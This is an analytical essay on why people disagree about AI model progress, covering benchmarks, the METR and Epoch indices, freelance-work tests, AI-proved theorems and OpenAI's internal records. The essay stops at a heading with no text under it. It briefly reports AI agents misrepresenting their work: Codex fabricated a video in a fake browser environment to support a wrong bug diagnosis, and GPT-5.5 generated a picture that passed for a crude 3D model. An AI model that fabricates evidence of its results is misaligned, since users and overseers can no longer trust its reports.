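# Why informed people disagree about whether AI models have improved

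## What it means to say that a model has improved

AI companies release new language models every few months, and people who use them daily disagree about how much better each one is than the last. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "improved", which people apply to different products, kinds of work and measures of success. Ignorance of the subject is not the cause, because programmers, researchers and professional forecasters hold opposing views.

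In April 2026, OpenAI offered a free voice mode for talking to ChatGPT aloud. It also sold Codex, a coding agent that works through a programming job by itself, reading files and running programs as it goes. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher from OpenAI's founding team, observed that voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" from Instagram videos while the most expensive version of Codex would work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire code base. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who quoted the remark, added that he thought many people didn't realize voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, with training data that ended in April 2024. A person who knew ChatGPT from talking to it and a person who paid for Codex could therefore give accurate but very different accounts of what OpenAI's technology could do.

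The age of the model explains only part of this. One well-known trick question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and models have recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy as later complaining that Opus 4.7, then a state-of-the-art model from Anthropic, could reorganize a code base of 100,000 lines but still recommended walking.

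### Models, products and tests

A language model is a trained program, consisting of a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn one text into another. These numbers stop changing when training ends, but developers often revise a model after releasing it. Researchers who need to know exactly what they tested therefore use a snapshot, which is a dated and fixed version. A company can change the model it offers under a product name such as ChatGPT, or offer several models under that name at once. In April 2026, for example, people speaking to ChatGPT were using an older model than people typing to it.

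Between the model and its user there is usually a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files, memory and instructions. An old model in a better harness can finish jobs that it used to fail, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The Decoder, a news site about AI, distinguished the two in its account of Karpathy's argument, describing GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 as models, and Codex and Claude Code as harnesses for them. Karpathy had written of the "Codex model", and specialists often blur the distinction in this way. One harness can also be built on top of another. In a February 2026 remark that Willison collected, Karpathy discussed programs such as OpenClaw, which add scheduling and a kind of persistence to an existing agent.

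A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs one that comes up throughout this dispute. METR times people on a large suite of tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and works out each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Most benchmarks use verifiable tasks, whose results a machine can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. A private evaluation is a test whose tasks, and often whose results, the tester does not publish. It may be a company's internal suite or ten questions that a programmer tries on every new release.

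### What the claim leaves unstated

Saying only that a model has improved leaves five questions open, and two people who answer them differently can disagree without contradicting each other.

1. On which tasks? METR's November 2026 tests found some capabilities still growing exponentially, yet when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
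2. In which version and setup? Opus 4.6 in a bare chat window can suggest a change to a program, while Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code can make the change, run the tests and try again.
3. Compared with what? The time horizon of leading models was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, by the reckoning of ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which is 37% faster than the 185 days of 2024 but 56% faster than the long-run figure of 210.
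4. By what standard? In a discussion of surveys, METR (2026) noted that people had overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average, so a verdict by feel and a verdict by the clock can differ widely.
5. Reported by whom? In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside reviewers with access to private data agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

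The question about tasks causes the most confusion in ordinary conversation, because people judge a model on the tasks they give it, not on its average across all tasks. Each person has a task mix, which is the kinds of task they give a model, weighted by how much each one matters to them. Suppose that a new model succeeds 40 percentage points more often than its predecessor at programming and 2 points more often at writing letters. For someone whose mix is nine parts programming to one part letters, the weighted gain is 36.2 points. For someone with the opposite mix, it is 5.8 points. The same release can therefore seem like a major advance in one office and a minor update in another.

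A real claim can illustrate all five answers. In November 2026, a claim circulated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. It came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, studying the company's internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The tasks were mostly well-defined ones with clear answers. The comparison was with Anthropic's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The public version used a capability index as its standard, a single number estimated from a model's scores on many benchmarks. The result depended considerably on the method. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one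 analyzed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when the calculation included models from other companies.

The choice of model versions mattered as much as the arithmetic, because METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding and considers it alarming, but concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz also quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who holds that the acceleration appears only when the internal models are counted. METR is independent of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The doubling may well be right, and people who have noticed no change of pace in the products on sale are not contradicting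 it, but the public has no way to check it.

### Capability, reliability, usefulness and economic effect

A claim that a model has improved also needs to specify whether the gain is in capability or reliability. Capability is what a model can do on a stated kind of task, under stated conditions, and reliability is how consistently it does it. The two can grow at different rates in the same model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate, against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. At an 80% success rate, the figures were 25 minutes and 20 minutes. A user of the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), compared these numbers in *tdko's Shortform*. The gain over o3 was 45 minutes (49%) at the 50% success rate, but only 5 minutes (25%) for anyone who needed the model to succeed 80% of the time.

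How useful a tool is depends on who uses it and for what work, and an unreliable tool can still be very useful. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes asking Codex to find the change to a program that had introduced a bug. Codex named several wrong changes, then produced a convincing video in which the feature worked before one of those changes and failed after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that Codex had made the video in an artificial browser environment built to fake the bug. The next change Codex named was the correct one, and Luu still considered the episode "a huge time saver". That verdict depended on Luu's ability to catch the fabrication, and a user without the skill or patience to check would have accepted the wrong answer.

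A model can also become more capable without benefiting a given group of users. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers (people who maintain publicly shared software) took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. From a second experiment, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals range from a clear saving to a 9% slowdown.

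The second experiment had trouble recruiting developers, and anyone who tries to repeat it will face the same problem. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from it, so their absence pushes the estimate down. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not measure working time well for people who ran several agents at once. The researchers think the true speedup is likely larger than their figures, which they consider an unreliable signal. Comparing the two experiments therefore does not give a clean measurement of how much the tools improved in between.

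Individual testimony has a similar weakness, because a person's earlier and later remarks may be about different tasks. In October 2025 Karpathy defended a remark that coding agents were "net unhelpful" for nanochat, his compact program for training a chatbot. In February 2026, in a post that Willison reproduces, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work" before December and had basically worked since. The later remark was about programming in general, while the earlier one was about an unusual code base, full of precisely arranged code unlike most of what is on the internet. Even in October, Karpathy had called the agents very good at routine code. Some of the change in his assessment surely reflects better models, and some of it reflects the difference in tasks.

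Economic effect is what AI does to output, costs and profits across firms or a whole economy, and it is even further removed from what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to the public code repository of Codex, and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, on 8% of the days when someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026, the work would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something else, and work that would have taken them longer is not necessarily more valuable.

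The chief economist of the asset manager Apollo Global wrote in October 2026 that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the tech sector and had not yet shown up in productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). Findings like this don't prove that the models have stalled, though people sometimes cite them as proof. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organizational change limits the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities does. If so, models can become much more capable while measured productivity stays flat for years. A model's economic effect can also grow while the model stays the same, as firms rearrange their work around it.

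### The dispute since 2023

The subject of the argument has changed several times. In 2023, users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, complained that it had become worse since its release, and a study comparing two of its versions gave them figures to cite. Late in 2024, people began to discuss a slowdown after the press reported that the newest models in training at the large laboratories were falling short of their makers' hopes. GPT-5 disappointed enough people in August 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) addressed a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to readers whom the disappointment had moved toward their position, while ryan_greenblatt judged that year's progress probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, though without any very large jump. In April 2026, Karpathy turned from the models to their users, arguing that casual users of free or outdated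 products and professionals with the latest coding agents were talking past each other. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI released *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers used coding agents. Three days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the records in that account, and similar ones from Google, with the famous charts based on METR's time horizons, and argued that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

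## The view that improvement has been large and general

People who think the improvement has been large and general argue mainly from the agreement between different kinds of evidence. A company can raise a model's score on one benchmark by training it for that kind of question. Such training is a weaker explanation when scores rise on dozens of benchmarks at once, when human judges accept more of a model's paid work, and when models solve mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew.

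People who hold this view also point to how far models have come. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recall in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that AI systems struggled with grade-school word problems five years ago. In late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that leading models passed the experts within about a year. They find that models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or beating it in one to two years.

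### Putting many tests on one scale

Single benchmarks work poorly for comparing models over long periods. On a hard test, early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the top (which testers call saturation), so the test separates models only in the few months or years between. Two models may also have no test in common. Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to solve these problems, and Ho, Denain and colleagues describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

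The method gives each benchmark two numbers and each model one. A benchmark's difficulty is the level of capability at which a model would score 50%. Its slope is how quickly scores climb around that point: steep if the questions are all about equally hard, shallow if they range from easy to very hard. A model's capability is its position on the same scale as the difficulties. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens out near 0% and 100%, links the three numbers:

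expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to estimate how capable 179 models were and how hard 38 benchmarks were, without deciding in advance which benchmarks were hard. A computer started every model and benchmark at the same level, then adjusted all the levels together until the expected scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

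The index can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose several older models took both Test 1 and Test 2, and their scores put the difficulty of Test 1 at 130 and that of Test 2 at 150, with a slope of 0.1 for each. An old model with a capability of 130 would have scored 50% on Test 1 and 12% on Test 2. A new model, Model A, takes only Test 1 and scores 73%, which on the curve corresponds to 10 points above the test's difficulty, so its capability is 140. Another new model, Model B, takes only Test 2 and scores 38%, which corresponds to 5 points below the test's difficulty, so its capability is 145. Model B is more capable, although its score is only about half as high. The formula also predicts what each new model would score on the test it didn't take.

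| Model | Test 1 (difficulty 130) | Test 2 (difficulty 150) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 27% (predicted) | 140 |
| B | 82% (predicted) | 38% | 145 |

This is possible because the older models' scores show how much harder one test is than the other. With only A and B, it would be impossible to tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a hard test. The real index uses more evidence per model than the example, and Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a value.

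The scale is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the gap between capability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 166 is 16 points above GPT-5, a lead four-fifths as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

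### The trend and its weak points

Ho and colleagues did not give their program the models' release dates, but the capability of the best model at each date still rose in a fairly straight line. People who believe in steady, general progress find this persuasive. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the public index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since the first of these came out in September 2024, the best models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

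Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a value of 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Epoch AI warns that values can move slightly whenever it refits the index. Fable 5.1's value differs by two points between the two reports, which is as large as its gap to the leader in Lee's. Small differences at the top therefore deserve little weight, but a gain of 16 points since GPT-5 deserves more.

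The evidence for the apparent acceleration is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on synthetic data with a constant rate of progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data, the later pace was 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the threshold of 2 they had been using. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up by about 40% in 2024, which gives the acceleration some support, but both measures lean towards technical work and could share a bias.

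A more basic objection is that an index depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues concede that theirs probably favors mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general lack realism and cover only part of the work that people pay for. The weighting can also be arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much in the fit, even though the questions stayed the same. Companies can also train their models for well-known tests, and the quality of the tests varies. Mantell and Stewart report eight new benchmark reviews. One benchmark was rated "Verified" and three "Flawed", while the other four reviews lacked enough information for a verdict.

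The hardest tests pose a different problem because the curve is nearly flat at low scores. On a test with a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 would score 0.7%, and a model with a capability of 140 would score 1.8%. Ten points of capability, most of a year's progress at the recent pace, would raise the score by only about one percentage point, a difference that chance could easily hide. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. When a leading model scores near 100% on the old tests and near zero on the newest, its scores provide little information for the fit.

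Users who look only at a single number can miss differences that matter to them. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

Defenders of the index have answers to much of this. Companies may publish only their flattering scores, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, whatever the outcome. People who distrust the choice of benchmarks can refit the index on the ones they prefer. Although it is a single number, the index accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, with a median rank correlation of 0.73, although a wide spread of release dates inflates such figures.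 *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between two models.

These replies address the suspicion that companies have cherry-picked the scores well, but they are less effective against the suspicion that the tests are the wrong ones, because refitting cannot include work that no benchmark covers.

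### Paid work, judged by people

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to test such work directly in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, the index contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Scale AI, which developed the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

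An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, plus photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. In another, the client wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a recorded voiceover. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the paid professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

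In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of 240. By the middle of 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 of the 240 projects. It also reported about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, roughly eight times the best result of a year before.

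Using human judges makes these figures more credible. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with people about older models. When tried on newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges passed. A bathroom redesign shows how such a judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that supposedly showed its 3D model, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this.

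However, the rise from 2.5% reflects changes in harnesses and budgets as well as in models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety put each model in a stronger harness. Agents could operate a graphical desktop with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized their work until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to use. The Center argues, reasonably, that a weak setup would understate what models can do and that people who pay for agents use them in similar harnesses. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is stronger evidence of a better model, since both worked in Claude Code.

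There are also reasons to be cautious about the latest figure. Anthropic published it in the announcement of its own product, and the verdict on Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page is "Not enough info". A sixteenfold rise in the rate also doesn't make a model sixteen times as capable. The index counts only work that matches a professional's, so a model can improve a great deal without scoring, then gain quickly once many of its projects are close to that standard. Even Fable 5.2 falls short of the standard on most projects.

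Supporters also point to kinds of work that earlier models could not do at all. Anthropic reports that in testing before release, its 5.2 models designed three working electronic devices from scratch, helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and in 30 hours turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In Epoch AI's tests, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Outsiders ran the game test, but the devices and migrations come from the seller's own list of successes, which does not include failures. Margondai and colleagues give most weight to results that outsiders have graded or audited, or that involve problems designed to be new. By that standard, the best evidence comes from mathematics.

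### Proofs that nobody had written

A model can do well on a published benchmark because the questions or answers were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Proofs of previously unproved theorems avoid this problem because the model has no existing proof to recall. Readers also don't have to trust the company that reports the result, because mathematicians can read the proof, and a computer can check every step if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July 2026. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning to find the result already verified, as Roytburg recounts in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026).

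Single triumphs like this could be misleading, so counts are more useful. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The ranking matters because a company could easily fill a list with obscure questions that no one had seriously tried. Among the top 300 problems, 95 were resolved in 2026. People working without AI resolved seven of those, and AI systems or people working with them resolved the other 88, according to figures in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

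The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with internal Claude models. It is the claim that, for a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced, all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on the strip's center line. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in any band of fixed width within the strip. A 199-page proof from an OpenAI model then excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side, about six weeks before the full hypothesis was proved.

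That October proof was part of an OpenAI release covering 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it failed on roughly nine in ten. Several hundred new results is an extraordinary number for mathematics as a field, but a mathematician who needed one particular problem solved would usually not have got a solution.

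The models do recombine what they have read to some extent, but in doing so they have solved problems on which experts had been stuck. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognizes a favorite technique of his, from two published papers, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative and says he is stunned. The solutions themselves were not in the literature, and mathematicians also apply known methods to new problems.

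OpenAI's October results came from most broad areas of mathematics, which weakens another doubt, that AI succeeded only in a convenient part of the subject. That doubt had some basis in August. Until then, AI's greatest successes had been answers to problems posed by Paul Erdős, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) observed, and mathematicians were asking what made those problems special. The models also do more than find counterexamples, the single cases that refute a general claim. Counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

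It is harder to say how far mathematics represents other work. A proof checker can reject a thousand bad attempts with little effort, but no such checker exists for a floor plan or a letter to an angry customer. Aaronson also concedes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the results have no direct practical use so far, though he has little patience with people who dwell on this. He replies that mathematical progress eventually leads to progress in science and technology, and he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some of them practical. He may well be right, but later benefits wouldn't show that today's models are better at ordinary work.

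The better reply is that models also improved outside mathematics. Fable 5, which resolved the Jacobian conjecture, had nearly twice the automation rate of Opus 4.8 on freelance projects. Those projects include designing jewelry, which has little in common with algebra. We would not expect a model trained narrowly for proofs to improve at both.

Models can improve generally and still fall short at a particular job. Epoch AI gave leading models realistic tasks from its own work, which in the October round ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In the November round, none of the six models tested, including the two with the highest ECI values, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). People who believe in large and general gains can answer that a pass mark doesn't show progress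 below it, and that results on the freelance projects were almost as poor a year earlier, when the best agent failed 234 out of 240.

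## The view that gains on tests have not reached real work

In March 2025 Dean Valentine, a founder of a computer security start-up, complained on the forum LessWrong that new models scored higher and higher on public tests but made almost no difference to the company's product. The product searches large programs for security holes, a job usually done by specialists called penetration testers. Soon after the company began work in mid-2024, its founders replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parts of the tool, and scores on their private benchmark rose almost to the maximum. The next two versions, 3.6 and 3.7, brought a small gain and then a smaller one. No other model they tried, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, made a significant difference to the benchmark scores or to their developers' ability to find new bugs. The tool kept improving, but Valentine credited ordinary engineering.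 Founders of start-ups in other industries told Valentine much the same story.

People who take this view accept that scores have risen. They doubt that the scores measure what customers need.

One commenter wondered whether the private benchmark was saturated, which might explain the flat scores but not why the developers found no more bugs than before. Valentine also told another reader that the tool's progress had leveled off below the standard of a human professional, and that it made mistakes a professional would not make.

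### Cheating, poor tests or models that want for candor

Valentine suspected that AI companies did some cheating on benchmarks. The companies compete for investors, staff and prestige, nobody had ever sued one for training a model on test questions, and nearly all the benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic cited at their launches had public questions. But Valentine guessed that cheating accounted for only part of the gains.

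The replies suggest that it was a small part. One commenter pointed to Kagi, a paid search engine that tests models on mostly private questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% and the October 2024 version of its predecessor 44%, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 69% and GPT-4o 48%. Another commenter, who worked at Google DeepMind, described several safeguards against test questions leaking into training data, but did not promise that they caught everything. This commenter conceded that the company works to raise its scores on well-known benchmarks and probably overfits to some of them, and that benchmarks had mostly stopped predicting usefulness. The concession supports Valentine's case better than an accusation of fraud does, because a company can overfit to a benchmark without breaking any rule.

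Valentine's second explanation was that the tests were too much like school exams. A person who does well on an IQ test will often do well at other mental work, but people don't train for IQ tests, whereas developers train models on the kinds of question that benchmarks contain. Most benchmark questions were also short and self-contained. To find a security hole, by contrast, a model has to navigate a program too large to read at once, work out what the program is supposed to protect, and understand the code well enough to see where that protection fails. A commenter who ran evaluations at OpenAI replied that the progress was "narrow", with overwhelming evidence of large gains in mathematics and tightly defined programming but weaker evidence for broader and vaguer tasks.

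The remaining explanation concerned the models' behavior. Valentine's customers already had more security alerts than they could handle, so the tool was supposed to report only holes an attacker could actually use. Even when told this, the models reported "potential" problems. Valentine thought training had taught them to sound clever in conversation, where pointing out a possible flaw looks better than saying the code is fine. A person chatting with a model can ignore a needless warning, but in a product that passes a model's output to another step, the later step will build on that warning.

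Some readers had found ways around this. One told models to list every mistake and then decide which were worth raising. Another, who did the same kind of security work, made models supply an input that would trigger the supposed vulnerability, and had a program check that the input reached the relevant line of code. That reader had also seen little benefit from OpenAI's reasoning models, but suspected that they needed different instructions, which nobody on the team had seriously worked on. The models may therefore have already been capable of some of the missing gain.

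The post is about the models of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones. A later commenter, who had friends auditing software for the Solana blockchain, described a sudden rush of large rewards for bugs and said the auditors agreed that AI had reached a new level at their job. That is hearsay, but it comes from the field in which Valentine had seen so little change. The general complaint that gains on tests have not reached real work has outlasted Valentine's complaint about that field. Schoon's *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance* (2026) describes a report, published around the model's launch in September 2026, that Gemini 4 struggled in real use despite impressive scores. Google disputed this.

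### How METR measures the length of a task

One reader had a simpler explanation for Valentine's result. Finding a security hole in a large program probably takes a professional much more than an hour, and METR's measurements at the time gave little reason to expect models to succeed at tasks that long.

METR introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. METR plots a model's success rate against the time that people needed for the same tasks, on a logarithmic scale, and fits an S-shaped curve that falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours,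 or that it can do half of all two-hour jobs in an office.

Saturation is a problem for this measure too. METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Within weeks, the new suite was almost too easy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the suite had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. For many of the long tasks, METR had also guessed how long a person would take instead of measuring it.

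METR published its next update on November 20, 2026, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure", as Cotra had found in the spring. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

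Results were much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and Newsroom America adds that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards each success. It works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and less well when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. Benchmarks also favor answers that a computer can check, so they may be concentrated on the tasks where training works best.

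Two recent reanalyses help show how reliable METR's time horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could change too if METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

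*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's trend is good evidence of rapid progress on tasks like METR's, but a doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress.

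### Records of work inside OpenAI

AI companies can see what happens when their own staff give agents real work. OpenAI published figures on this in September and November 2026. It obtained both the success rates and the task lengths differently from METR.

For its September account, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether coding agents had succeeded in researchers' sessions and to estimate how long a person would have needed. Nobody timed a person doing the same tasks. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If those were mostly unnoticed failures, the success rates are too high. OpenAI updated the method for its November figures, which EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

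On tasks that take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are large gains in real work over seven months, so the strict version of the skeptical view, that progress on tests brings no progress in practice, is wrong at least for OpenAI's researchers.

The kind of task mattered as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

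The 25% covers only unassisted success, so the remaining 75% should not be read as failures. The technology site TechRadar made that mistake in the summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a correction halfway through can still save its user most of a day. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, but they evidently find them useful.

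OpenAI warns that the figures do not isolate changes in capability, because researchers may have changed what they give to agents. The effect could be large. If half of the tasks in some month were monitoring and half were serving code, agents would succeed on 52% of them at the rates above. If researchers then gave them 70% monitoring and 30% serving code, the success rate would rise to about 63% with the same model. The figures can also understate improvement, because people who have come to trust an agent start giving it harder work. OpenAI's September account shows that the mix of tasks did change between January and August, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring.

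OpenAI's percentages can be turned into rough time horizons by drawing a METR-style curve through the two rates for each month, with each band of task lengths placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The curve crosses 50% at about 51 minutes in March and about 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The horizon at 80% success rises much less, from about 13 minutes to about 16. These numbers are very approximate, because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizons fall far below both of them. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's agents became able to do much longer tasks some of the time, without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

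### Naam's comparison of tests with real work

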